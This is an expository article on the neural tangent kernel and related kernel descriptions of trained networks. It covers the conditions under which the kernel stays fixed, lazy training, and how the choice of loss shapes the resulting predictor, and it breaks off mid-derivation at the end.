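# Kernel descriptions of trained neural networks: the neural tangent kernel, its relatives, and their dependence on the training loss

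## What does it mean to describe a trained network with a kernel?

A kernel description of a neural network expresses the network's output on a new input in terms of the training examples, each of which contributes according to its similarity to that input. The kernel is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. A network is normally written instead as a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the network will behave. Kernel methods are much better understood mathematically, and for some of them the result of training is the solution to a set of linear equations. Researchers who describe networks with kernels hope to apply some of that understanding to networks.

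The best-known link between neural networks and kernel methods is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a single fixed kernel governs training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A network of finite width also has a kernel, but it can change during training. Both cases start from the same equation, which can be derived in a few lines of calculus.

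### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel K assigns a number K(x, x′) to any two inputs x and x′, whether these are images, sentences or plain numbers. It has to meet two conditions. It must be symmetric, so that K(x, x′) = K(x′, x), and it must be positive semi-definite. To state the second condition, take any inputs x_1, …, x_n and write the values K(x_i, x_j) into a square table, the Gram matrix. The kernel is positive semi-definite if, for every such choice of inputs and all real numbers c_1, …, c_n,

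Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0.

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, show what the condition is for. It holds exactly when there is a feature map φ, a rule that turns each input into a vector, such that K(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The double sum is then the squared length of the vector Σ_i c_i φ(x_i), and a squared length cannot be negative. (They write "positive definite" for this condition, where most texts on linear algebra keep that name for the stricter case in which the sum is zero only if every c_i is zero.)

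Some tables of similarity scores fail this test. Suppose three photographs A, B and C each score 1 with themselves, A scores 1 with B, B scores 1 with C, and A scores 0 with C. With coefficients 1, −1 and 1, the double sum is −1. No feature vectors can produce these scores, because A and B would need the same vector, and so would B and C, which would make the score of A with C 1 instead of 0.

A kernel machine is a predictor of the form

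f(x) = b + Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i),

where the sum runs over the training inputs, and the weights a_i and the constant b come out of training. Three points are enough to see one at work. Let the training inputs be the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 3 and 3, and let K(x, x′) = 2^(−|x − x′|), so that similarity is 1 for identical inputs and halves with every unit of distance. The Gram matrix is:

| | x_1 = 0 | x_2 = 1 | x_3 = 2 |
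|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x_2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x_3 = 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The simplest version of kernel regression sets b to zero and finds weights that reproduce the labels. This gives three linear equations in three unknowns, with solution a = (−2, 3, 2). At x = 1, the sum is −2 · 1/2 + 3 · 1 + 2 · 1/2 = 3, which is the label. At the new input x = 3, the similarities are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the prediction is −0.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 1.5. The point at 0 has label 0 but weight −2, which cancels the 2 that the other two points add to the prediction there.

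An exact fit is often a bad idea when the labels are noisy, so kernel ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the fitted function. *Geometric Learning with Positively Decomposable Kernels* (2023) gives the weights in closed form as a = (K + NcI)⁻¹y, where K is the Gram matrix, N the number of training points, c the strength of the penalty, I the identity matrix and y the list of labels. With Nc = 1, the weights in the example become about −0.48, 1.31 and 1.23, and the predictor returns 0.48, 1.69 and 1.77 at the training points instead of the labels.

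In either version, training fixes the three weights. The same −2, 3 and 2 that gave 1.5 at x = 3 give 0 at x = −1, because the new input changes only the similarities. A predictor is a kernel machine only if neither the a_i nor b depends on x. Without this condition, one could write almost any function g as a "kernel machine" by setting a_1 = g(x)/K(x, x_1) and the other weights to zero. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rewrites trained networks as sums of this kind, but remarks that his a_i and b do depend on x.

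For ordinary kernel methods, the representer theorem guarantees the strict form. As Hofmann and colleagues state it, the theorem concerns the space of functions that a given kernel generates. For any loss (a measure of how badly a function fits the labels) plus a penalty that grows with the function's norm, every function in the space that minimises the total is a sum Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i) with constant weights. A different loss changes the weights but not the kernel, which is chosen before training. In a trained network, the loss can affect the kernel as well.

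### Networks and their losses

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build a network from neurons arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the products and one more adjustable number, and passes the sum through a fixed, usually nonlinear function. The adjustable numbers from all the neurons are the network's parameters, which can be collected in a vector θ. The network's output on an input x is written f(x; θ), or f(x) for short.

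Training adjusts the parameters θ to make a loss small. The loss on one training example with label y_i is ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), and L(θ) is the sum over all examples. Some authors use the average instead, which only multiplies the formulas below by 1/N. The standard loss for predicting a quantity is the squared loss, ½(f(x_i) − y_i)².

For sorting inputs into classes the standard choice is cross-entropy. A classifier has one raw output per class, and these raw outputs are its logits. They can be any real numbers, so a further function, softmax, turns them into probabilities:

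p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the network's probability for the correct class, so it is 0.41 here if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. It computes the gradient of L, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

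θ_(s+1) = θ_s − η ∇L(θ_s),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Letting the steps become infinitely small turns this rule into a differential equation, gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Theorists prefer the continuous version, gradient flow, because it is easier to analyze. *Neural Tangent Kernels* (Sutherland, 2023) describes the usual procedure as proving a result for gradient flow and then checking that real steps stay close enough to it. Domingos considers the approximation generally good in practice, since learning rates have to be small (he mentions 10⁻³) to keep training from diverging. He leaves open what happens when the steps are too large for the approximation to hold.

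### The equation behind every kernel description

Gradient flow is a statement about parameters. What one wants to know is how the output moves, including the output at an input x outside the training data. Two uses of the chain rule lead from one to the other. The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs on the training examples, so its gradient splits into one term per example:

∇L(θ) = Σ_i ∂ℓ/∂f(x_i) · ∇f(x_i).

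Here ∇f(x_i) is the list of derivatives of the output at x_i with respect to every parameter. The output at x, for its part, changes because the parameters change:

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt.

Putting gradient flow and the split gradient into this last line gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ_t(x, x_i) · ∂ℓ/∂f(x_i), with Θ_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function Θ_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Its feature map sends an input to the parameter gradient of the network's output at that input, so the feature space has as many dimensions as the network has parameters. The kernel is the inner product of two such gradients, which makes it symmetric and positive semi-definite.

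Each term of the sum has two factors. One of them, Θ_t(x, x_i), measures how much a change at x_i moves the output at x. A small parameter step in the direction that raises the output at x_i most steeply also changes the output at x, in proportion to Θ_t(x, x_i). A large positive value means that the two outputs rise and fall together, and a negative value means that they move in opposite directions. If the value is zero, training on x_i has no immediate effect on the output at x. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) describes the tangent kernel the same way, as the effect that an update on one sample has on the predictions for others.

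The other factor, ∂ℓ/∂f(x_i), is the loss derivative. It sets the strength and direction of the push at x_i, and because of the minus sign, a positive derivative pushes down. For the squared loss it equals the prediction error, f(x_i) − y_i (*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, 2021). For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to a logit is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Domingos gives −1/p because he treats the probability p of the correct class, rather than the logit, as the network's output. Either convention works, provided the loss derivative and the kernel's gradients use the same output.

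A network with two parameters illustrates the equation. Let f(x) = u · w · x, start at u = w = 1, and train with the squared loss on one example, x_1 = 1 with label 4. The gradient of the output at x is (wx, ux), so the tangent kernel is Θ(x, x′) = (u² + w²)xx′, which is 2xx′ at the start. The output at x_1 is 1 and the loss derivative is 1 − 4 = −3, so the output at any x initially changes at the rate 2x · 3 = 6x. At x = 10, which is not in the training data, the output initially rises ten times as fast as at the training example.

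The derivation's only approximation is that training takes infinitely small steps. It holds for any width, any depth and any differentiable loss. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give it for a general loss. They call the tangent kernel "empirical" at finite width because its values depend on the random initial parameters. If the network has several logits, Θ_t(x, x_i) is a matrix with a row and a column for each logit, since updating the parameters to change one logit can also change the others.

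Let g_i be the loss derivative at x_i. By the chain rule again, the total loss changes at the rate −Σ_i Σ_j g_i g_j Θ_t(x_i, x_j) under gradient flow. The double sum is never negative, because the kernel is positive semi-definite, so the loss can never rise. Both standard losses are also convex as functions of the outputs, although they are usually far from convex as functions of the parameters. Jacot and colleagues use this convexity to show that if the kernel is fixed and strictly positive definite on the training data, the outputs move towards the lowest possible loss and cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum.

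### From a rate of change to a prediction

A kernel machine gives a prediction, while the evolution equation only gives the speed at which a prediction is changing. For this reason *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* raises an objection to the word "kernel" itself and compares Θ_t to a Hamiltonian, the quantity in physics that generates the motion of a system. To get a prediction one has to add up the changes over the whole of training, from time 0 to the end at time T:

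f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ_i ∫ Θ_t(x, x_i) · ∂ℓ/∂f(x_i) dt.

If Θ_t were the same kernel K throughout training, it could be taken out of the integral. Each training example would then have the weight a_i = −∫ ∂ℓ/∂f(x_i) dt, which does not depend on x, so a network whose output starts at zero everywhere would end as a kernel machine in the strict sense. With the squared loss and enough training time, the result is ordinary kernel regression, as Sutherland shows by solving the equation. If a network had the constant tangent kernel 2^(−|x − x′|), training it on the three points above would lead to the weights −2, 3 and 2.

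But Θ_t may change during training, because a neural network's output is not linear in its parameters and so the gradients in Θ_t depend on their current values. The two-parameter network reaches its label of 4 at u = w = 2, where the tangent kernel is 8xx′, four times what it was at the start. With a label of 9 it would have ended at 18xx′, so the final kernel also depends on the labels. Here only the scale of the kernel changes. In a network with nonlinear layers, the relative similarities can change too, and two inputs that hardly affected each other early in training may affect each other strongly later. When they do, K can't be factored out of the integral to leave a weight that is independent of x.

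The push depends on the loss. For example, a two-class classifier might have a single logit f, where 1/(1 + exp(−f)) is the probability of class 1. If f = 3 on an example of class 1, the probability is 0.95 and the cross-entropy derivative is −0.05, so training pushes the output up slightly. With the squared loss and a label of 1, the derivative is 3 − 1 = 2, so training pushes the output down strongly. These pushes determine how the parameters change, and the tangent kernel depends on the parameters. Two training runs with the same initial network and data but different losses will therefore generally arrive at different kernels.

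## What must hold for the neural tangent kernel to stay fixed?

Jacot and colleagues proved two results about the tangent kernel in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where it becomes the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Before training, the kernel does not depend on the network's random initial parameters, and during training it stays fixed. Both results require a particular scaling of the network. The second also requires the size of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs, added up over training, to stay bounded.

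### Dividing by the square root of the width

A neuron in a wide network adds up contributions from all n neurons in the layer below. If these contributions are independent, random in sign and about 1 in size, their sum is about √n in size, so it grows without limit as the layer widens. Jacot and colleagues therefore divide the sum by √n. If layer l has n_l neurons, the next layer computes

h^(l+1)(x) = W^(l) a^(l)(x) / √n_l + β b^(l), with a^(l)(x) = σ(h^(l)(x)) and a^(0)(x) = x.

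Here W^(l) contains the weights and b^(l) the biases, σ is the activation function (the fixed nonlinear function inside each neuron), and β scales the biases. Every weight and bias starts as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is the last h, without σ applied to it.

Practitioners usually leave out the factor 1/√n_l and draw the weights with variance 1/n_l instead. An untrained network computes the same random functions either way, but its derivatives with respect to the weights are √n_l times larger in the usual version. Lee and colleagues show that the two versions train identically if the learning rates compensate for this, which requires a rate proportional to 1/n in the usual version. The kernel can therefore stay fixed in the usual version too.

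### The kernel before training

With this scaling, an untrained network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers widen, meaning that its outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel Σ of this process gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs over random draws of the parameters. The NTK builds on this kernel.

Both kernels can be computed layer by layer. The recursion starts with

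Θ^1(x, x′) = Σ^1(x, x′) = x · x′ / n_0 + β²,

where n_0 is the number of input coordinates. For the next step, let g and g′ be two normal variables with mean zero, variances Σ^l(x, x) and Σ^l(x′, x′), and covariance Σ^l(x, x′). Then

Σ^(l+1)(x, x′) = E[σ(g) σ(g′)] + β²,

Θ^(l+1)(x, x′) = Θ^l(x, x′) · E[σ′(g) σ′(g′)] + Σ^(l+1)(x, x′),

where E is the average over g and g′, and σ′ is the slope of σ. The last term of Θ^(l+1) comes from the parameters of the newest layer. The product before it comes from all the earlier layers, whose influence has to pass through the slopes of the newest neurons. The recursion contains no labels and no loss, only the architecture and the distribution of the initial parameters.

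Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose activation function is max(0, z), have a formula short enough to work out by hand. Leave out the biases, use inputs of length 1, and write u for the cosine of the angle between two inputs. Let the network be

f(x) = √(2/m) Σ_i v_i · max(0, w_i · x),

with m hidden neurons and standard normal v_i and w_i. The factor √2 keeps the variance of the initial output at 1. The derivative with respect to v_i is √(2/m) · max(0, w_i · x), so the output weights contribute an average over neurons to the tangent kernel. For large m, this average settles at

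κ_1(u) = u · κ_0(u) + √(1 − u²)/π, where κ_0(u) = 1 − arccos(u)/π.

The derivative with respect to w_i is √(2/m) · v_i · x if neuron i is active on x, and zero otherwise. A hidden neuron therefore contributes only if it is active on both inputs, which happens for a fraction κ_0(u)/2 of the neurons. Their combined contribution settles at u · κ_0(u), and the NTK is the sum u · κ_0(u) + κ_1(u):

| Cosine u | Angle | κ_0 | κ_1 (Gaussian-process kernel) | NTK |
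|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jacot and colleagues' scaling divides this kernel by 2n_0, which changes the speed of training but not the relative similarities. Adding a second hidden layer does change them. Applying the recursion once more gives 3 for identical inputs and about 0.69 for perpendicular ones, so the similarity of perpendicular inputs rises from 16% of the maximum to 23%.

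The κ_1 column also gives the kernel of a network that trains only its output weights. If such a network starts from random parameters and trains to convergence with the squared loss, its predictions follow the Gaussian process's Bayesian posterior. Training every layer replaces κ_1 with the NTK, and the predictions then generally no longer correspond to Bayesian inference. Lee and colleagues find that the outputs still follow a normal distribution, but not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

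At finite width, the tangent kernel varies around these values from one initialisation to the next. The variation shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold requires a network a hundred times as wide.

### The condition for constancy

A small case shows where the loss enters. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, consider a network with one hidden layer and a single number x as input:

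f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i v_i σ(w_i x),

where each v_i is fixed at 1 or −1 and training changes only the w_i. Its tangent kernel is

Θ_t(x, x′) = (x x′/m) Σ_i σ′(w_i x) σ′(w_i x′).

With g_j for the loss derivative at training input x_j, gradient flow moves each weight at the rate

dw_i/dt = −(v_i/√m) Σ_j g_j σ′(w_i x_j) x_j.

If the inputs and the slope of σ are bounded, each weight moves by time T at most a constant times 1/√m times the integral of Σ_j |g_j| from 0 to T. If the slope also changes smoothly, every term in the kernel's average changes by a similarly small amount, and so does the kernel. This argument depends on the loss only through the total size of its derivatives over the run.

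Jacot and colleagues' theorem extends this to any depth. Let D_t be the root-mean-square size of the loss derivatives on the training set at time t. The theorem requires the integral of D_t from 0 to T to stay stochastically bounded as the widths go to infinity. This means that for any probability p > 0, there is a bound, the same for all widths, that the integral exceeds with probability at most p. The tangent kernel then converges to the NTK at all times between 0 and T. The activation function's slope and second derivative must also be bounded. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because it has a corner at zero, but Jacot and colleagues use it in their experiments and suspect that the smoothness assumptions are unnecessary.

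The theorem does not require the squared loss or even a fixed loss, so it also covers networks whose training signal comes from another network, as in generative adversarial networks. The condition is easy to check for the squared loss. The loss derivatives are the prediction errors, whose overall size never rises under gradient flow, so the integral up to time T is at most T times their initial size. Cross-entropy also satisfies the condition over any fixed period, because its derivative with respect to each logit is at most 1 in size, although the integral can keep growing if training never stops.

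For the squared loss, Lee and colleagues prove the stronger result that the tangent kernel changes by at most order 1/√n throughout training, however long it lasts. This holds because the errors shrink exponentially, so their integral is finite even over infinite time. The rate at which they shrink depends on λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK's Gram matrix on the training data, which must be greater than zero. Two nearly identical inputs make λ_min small, because the network can hardly change its output on one without changing its output on the other. The width that the proof requires grows as 1/λ_min⁴.

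Their result covers gradient descent with finite steps as well as gradient flow. If the kernel is constant, a step with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. When η is greater than 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, this factor is below −1 for λ_max, so the error along that eigenvector grows with each step. Lee and colleagues require η to be less than 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Each step then shrinks the error along every eigenvector to at most 1 − ηλ_min times its previous size.

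In practice the kernel may move less than this bound allows. When Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 2^17 steps, the relative change in the tangent kernel fell roughly as 1/n, not 1/√n. This change was smaller than the variation between initialisations, so a finite network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the NTK did. Jacot and colleagues saw the same dependence on width in networks with four layers. After 200 steps the kernel had visibly inflated at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

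### Why wide networks become linear in their parameters

For small changes in the parameters, any smooth network is close to its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ_0:

f_lin(x; θ) = f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x) · (θ − θ_0).

This function is linear in the parameters, up to the constant f_0(x), but it can be as nonlinear in x as the original network. Its parameter gradient is always ∇f_0(x), so its tangent kernel never changes. Liu and colleagues show the converse: if the tangent kernel is the same at all parameter values, the model must be linear in its parameters. This requires proof because a constant kernel fixes only the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, which does not immediately rule out the gradients rotating together.

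The kernel stays fixed when the network is linear in its parameters over the region of parameter space that training covers. The deviation from linearity depends on the Hessian of the network's output (not of the loss), which is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to every pair of parameters. The spectral norm of this matrix measures the strongest curvature in any direction. If this norm stays below ε within a distance R of the starting point, the tangent kernel changes by at most a constant times εR within that distance.

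In the network with one hidden layer above, each weight w_i affects only its own neuron, so all the mixed second derivatives are zero. The remaining ones are

(1/√m) v_i σ″(w_i x) x²,

and the spectral norm is the largest of them in absolute value, which is of order 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient, by contrast, is (1/m) Σ_i x² σ′(w_i x)². This is an average, and it stays of order 1 however large m becomes. Making the network four times as wide therefore halves the curvature and leaves the gradient about as long as before. Liu and colleagues trace the difference to two ways of measuring a long vector. A vector with m entries of size 1/√m has length 1, which sets the size of the gradient, but its largest entry is only 1/√m, which sets the size of the Hessian. They extend the argument to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

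A wide network's kernel stays nearly fixed during training because the curvature along its path through parameter space is so small that the network remains nearly linear. People often say instead that the parameters hardly move, but this is true only of each parameter individually. Each one moves by only about 1/√m, but there are so many that the total distance in parameter space does not shrink with width. To change the output from f_0(x_i) to the label, the parameters must move a distance of at least the size of that change divided by the largest gradient norm along the path.

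This argument fails if the network applies a nonlinear function φ to its final output. The tangent kernel of φ(f) is

φ′(f(x)) · φ′(f(x′)) · Θ(x, x′),

so even if Θ is frozen, the kernel changes whenever training moves the outputs to a place where φ has a different slope. Suppose φ turns a logit into a probability p, which gives it the slope p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.95 on some input, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, and the kernel of that input with itself shrinks by a factor of about 28. Extra width cannot prevent this.

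Liu and colleagues tested the effect on 60 points in three classes, using networks with one hidden layer of 30 to a million neurons. They trained with cross-entropy until the loss fell below 10⁻⁴, and measured the kernels of the logits and of the softmax probabilities during the same runs. The logit kernel became more nearly constant as the width grew, but the probability kernel changed substantially at every width. A classifier's kernel therefore stays fixed in the infinite-width limit only if the softmax counts as part of the loss. Domingos treats the probability as the network's output, and that output's kernel is not fixed even in an infinitely wide network.

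A single narrow hidden layer also prevents the kernel from staying fixed. Liu and colleagues varied the width of one hidden layer from 3 to 1,000 neurons in a network whose other hidden layers each had 10,000. The change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of that layer's width.

Training can succeed even when the kernel changes. The same paper proves that a wide network with a nonlinear output converges to zero squared loss at an exponential rate, provided that the slope of φ stays bounded away from zero. Training needs the kernel's smallest eigenvalue on the data to stay well above zero, which is a much weaker requirement than a constant kernel.

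### Output scale and lazy training

Very narrow models can also have nearly constant kernels. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy if a model and its linearisation, started from the same parameters, follow nearly the same path until training stops. They argue that the scale of the model's output causes lazy training, and that width matters only through its effect on that scale.

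Their criterion comes from comparing two effects of one small gradient step: the relative drop in the loss and the relative change in the model's gradients. Training is lazy if the loss drops substantially before the gradients have changed much. For the squared loss, this happens when

κ = (initial error) × (size of the Hessian) / (size of the gradient)²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the model's output by a constant α multiplies the Hessian by α and the squared gradient by α². If the initial output is zero, the initial error stays the same, so κ falls as 1/α. A model whose output is a thousand times more sensitive to its parameters needs to move them only about a thousandth as far, and over such a short distance almost any smooth function is nearly straight.

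A wider version of the two-parameter network f(x) = u · w · x shows the effect exactly. Let

f(x) = α Σ_i u_i w_i x,

with m pairs of parameters, all starting at 1 or −1. Choose the signs so that half of the products u_i w_i are 1 and half are −1, which makes the initial output zero, and train on x = 1 with label 4. Under gradient flow, the products that start at 1 all grow to some value r, while those that start at −1 shrink to −1/r. The output at x = 1 is then α(m/2)(r − 1/r), and the tangent kernel has grown by the factor (r + 1/r)/2. When the output reaches 4, this factor equals

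√(1 + 16/(αm)²).

The growth depends only on the product αm:

| Output multiplier α | m = 4 | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 2.24 | 1.08 | 1.0008 |
| 1/m | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 |

With the multiplier 1/√m, the kernel freezes as the network widens, but with 1/m it more than quadruples at every width. A large multiplier α freezes the kernel even in a narrow network. With four pairs and α = 100, the kernel changes by a factor of 1.00005. Chizat and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer become lazy if αm goes to infinity with m. Setting α = 1/m instead leads to the mean-field limit, in which the kernel keeps changing and the network can learn features.

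The initial output must also be small compared with the scale. If all 10,000 products in the example started at 1 and α were 1/√m, the output would start at 100. Training would have to bring it down to 4, and the kernel would shrink to 4% of its initial size. In wide networks, random signs normally keep the initial output small because most of the neurons' contributions cancel.

Chizat and colleagues prove that if a rescaled model's output starts at zero, it stays within order 1/α of the linearised model's output up to any fixed time. Their proof works for any loss with a smooth gradient, convex or not, but the constants in the bound can grow exponentially with that time. To remove the time limit, they assume the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. The squared loss meets this condition, but cross-entropy doesn't because it flattens out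 as the network becomes confident.

Liu and colleagues dispute that rescaling explains the frozen kernel in wide networks. They point out that multiplying a model by α is equivalent to dividing its labels by α, so κ is small in a rescaled model because the model has almost nothing to learn. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the labels are ordinary and the initial error is of order 1, and κ is small because the Hessian is small.

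Part of this disagreement comes from how the labels are treated. It is equally valid to leave the labels of the rescaled model unchanged. The initial error then stays the same, and the ratio of the Hessian to the squared gradient falls as 1/α, just as it falls with width in a wide network. The 1/√m network also fits the description by Chizat and colleagues quite well. If all m neurons changed in the same direction by a fixed amount, the output would shift by about √m, so the change needed in training is small compared with what the network could produce. The Hessian argument adds an account of which architectures keep the kernel nearly fixed. From scale alone, one would not expect a softmax on the output or one narrow layer to make the kernel change during training.

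Lazy training is easier to analyse but not necessarily desirable. Chizat and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on labels generated by a three-neuron network, and made training lazier by increasing the variance of the initial weights. With two-dimensional inputs, both ordinary and lazy training fitted the data, but only ordinary training found the directions of the three neurons. With 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new inputs rose as the variance increased.

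### The solution for the squared loss

Once the kernel is constant, the evolution equation of the squared loss can be solved exactly. Let X stand for the training inputs, y for their labels and r(t) = f_t(X) − y for the list of errors. Write Θ for the Gram matrix Θ(X, X), and Θ(x, X) for the row of similarities between a new input x and the training inputs. The loss derivatives are the errors themselves, so on the training inputs

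dr/dt = −Θ r(t), and therefore r(t) = exp(−Θt) r(0).

The matrix exponential multiplies the part of the error along each eigenvector of Θ by e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. At a new input, the output changes at the rate −Θ(x, X) r(t). Integrating this from 0 to t gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−Θt)) (y − f_0(X)).

If all the eigenvalues are positive, the exponential vanishes as t grows, which leaves

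f(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f_0(X)).

At a training input, this returns the label. The inverse exists whenever the kernel is strictly positive definite on the data. Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel is strictly positive definite for distinct unit-length inputs when the network has biases, at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function.

Under the ReLU kernel from above, two training inputs 60° apart have a Gram matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0.94 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.94, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.06. If the labels are 3 and 1 and the initial output is zero, the network therefore learns the average of the labels faster than their difference. At t = 1, 5% of the error in the average remains, compared with 35% of the error in the difference. At the end of training, the weights on the two training inputs are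 1.63 and −0.27. An input halfway between them has a similarity of 1.60 to each, so its prediction is 1.60 · (1.63 − 0.27), or about 2.18.

In real data the eigenvalues can be much further apart. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457, for a nearly constant function, and a next largest of 0.00108. The network therefore learns the first pattern about 42 times as fast as the second. They suggest this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues tend to be the noisiest.

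The initial output f_0 stays in the final formula, so a trained wide network is not quite a kernel machine. The formula is the sum of kernel regression on the labels, Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y, and a remainder, f_0(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹f_0(X), which is zero at the training inputs and random elsewhere. The remainder disappears if the network starts with zero output everywhere, and it averages to zero over many random initialisations. Lee and colleagues compared the predicted mean and variance with those of 100 trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, and both matched well throughout training.

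No similar closed form is available for cross-entropy. Its derivatives depend on the outputs through the softmax, so the evolution equation is nonlinear even when the kernel is constant. Lee and colleagues solve it numerically.

### What each assumption is for

| Assumption | What it is needed for | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Width: all hidden layers grow while the training set stays the same | Averages over neurons settle at fixed values, and the curvature shrinks | The kernel varies between initialisations and drifts in training; one narrow layer is enough to cause drift |
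| Scaling: a factor 1/√n on each layer's sum, or its equivalent in the initial weights and learning rate | The outputs and the kernel stay finite while the Hessian vanishes | With 1/n on the output layer, the kernel changes at any width |
| Initialisation: independent random weights with mean zero | The kernel has a predictable starting value, and contributions cancel so that the output starts small compared with its scale | The output can start far from the labels, and training then changes the kernel on the way |
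| Step size: gradient flow, or a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max) in the result by Lee and colleagues | Errors shrink at every step | If steps are too large, errors grow and the parameters can leave the region where the network is nearly linear |
| Output layer: no nonlinear function after the final sum | The Hessian of the output vanishes with width | The kernel changes with the slope of the output function |
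| Duration: the integral of the loss derivatives stays bounded up to time T | The total movement of each weight stays small | The theorem gives no guarantee beyond T |
| Loss: any loss that meets the duration condition; the squared loss for the closed-form solution | The squared loss makes the evolution equation linear and its errors shrink exponentially | With other losses, the equation usually needs a numerical solution, and constancy up to T does not imply constancy for all time |

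## Where does the loss enter the kernel description?

The loss enters the evolution equation only through its derivatives. These derivatives, added up over training, set the weights on the training examples. They also affect how the parameters change during training, and therefore how the tangent kernel changes.

In lazy training, the kernel is the same for every loss and only the weights can differ, but two losses can still lead to opposite predictions.

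### One kernel, two predictors

The linear model f(x) = w · x has the fixed tangent kernel K(x, x′) = x · x′, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. Suppose it starts at w = (0, 0) and trains on two inputs, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (3, 1), both with label +1. No example with label −1 is needed because the model has no constant term, so an input x with label −1 is equivalent to −x with label +1.

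Gradient flow only ever adds multiples of x_1 and x_2 to w, so w = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 at all times, where a_i is minus the integral of the loss derivative at x_i. With the squared loss, training ends when both outputs equal 1:

a_1 + 3a_2 = 1 and 3a_1 + 10a_2 = 1.

The solution is a = (7, −2), which gives the predictor w = 7 · (1, 0) − 2 · (3, 1) = (1, −2).

The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f)), is cross-entropy for two classes with a single logit f and labels y = ±1. Its derivative for an example with label +1 is −1/(1 + exp(f)), which approaches zero as f grows but never reaches it. Both outputs therefore keep rising, but the output at (3, 1) rises faster, so the loss derivative for that example soon becomes negligible and its weight levels off at about 0.24. The weight on (1, 0) grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the training time. Its share of the total weight therefore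 approaches 1, and the direction of w approaches (1, 0).

The squared-loss predictor outputs 1 − 2 = −1 on the input (1, 1), while the logistic-loss predictor's output is positive. The disagreement comes from the example (3, 1), where the predictor (1, 0) outputs 3. The squared loss lowers this output to 1 by giving the example a negative weight, while the logistic loss does not.

More generally, if a loss always falls as y f rises, its derivative never pushes an output away from the label. If training starts from zero, each example's weight can then only have the same sign as its label. In the example above, this makes w a sum of (1, 0) and (3, 1) with nonnegative weights, so its second coordinate cannot be negative and no such loss can reach (1, −2) with this kernel.

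### Why the logistic loss maximises the margin

The direction (1, 0) is that of the maximum-margin predictor, the shortest vector w for which y_i (w · x_i) is at least 1 on every training example. Equivalently, its direction leaves the largest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest example. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) computes this predictor, and the examples for which y_i (w · x_i) is exactly 1 are its support vectors. Here the predictor outputs 1 at the input (1, 0) and 3 at the input (3, 1), so the first input is the only support vector.

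Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this direction if the model is linear and some w classifies all the examples correctly. This holds for any starting point and any small enough learning rate, even though the loss has no explicit term for the margin or the length of w.

The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss, exp(−y f), which behaves like the logistic loss when y f is large. With all labels equal to +1, gradient flow moves w at the rate

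Σ_i exp(−w · x_i) x_i.

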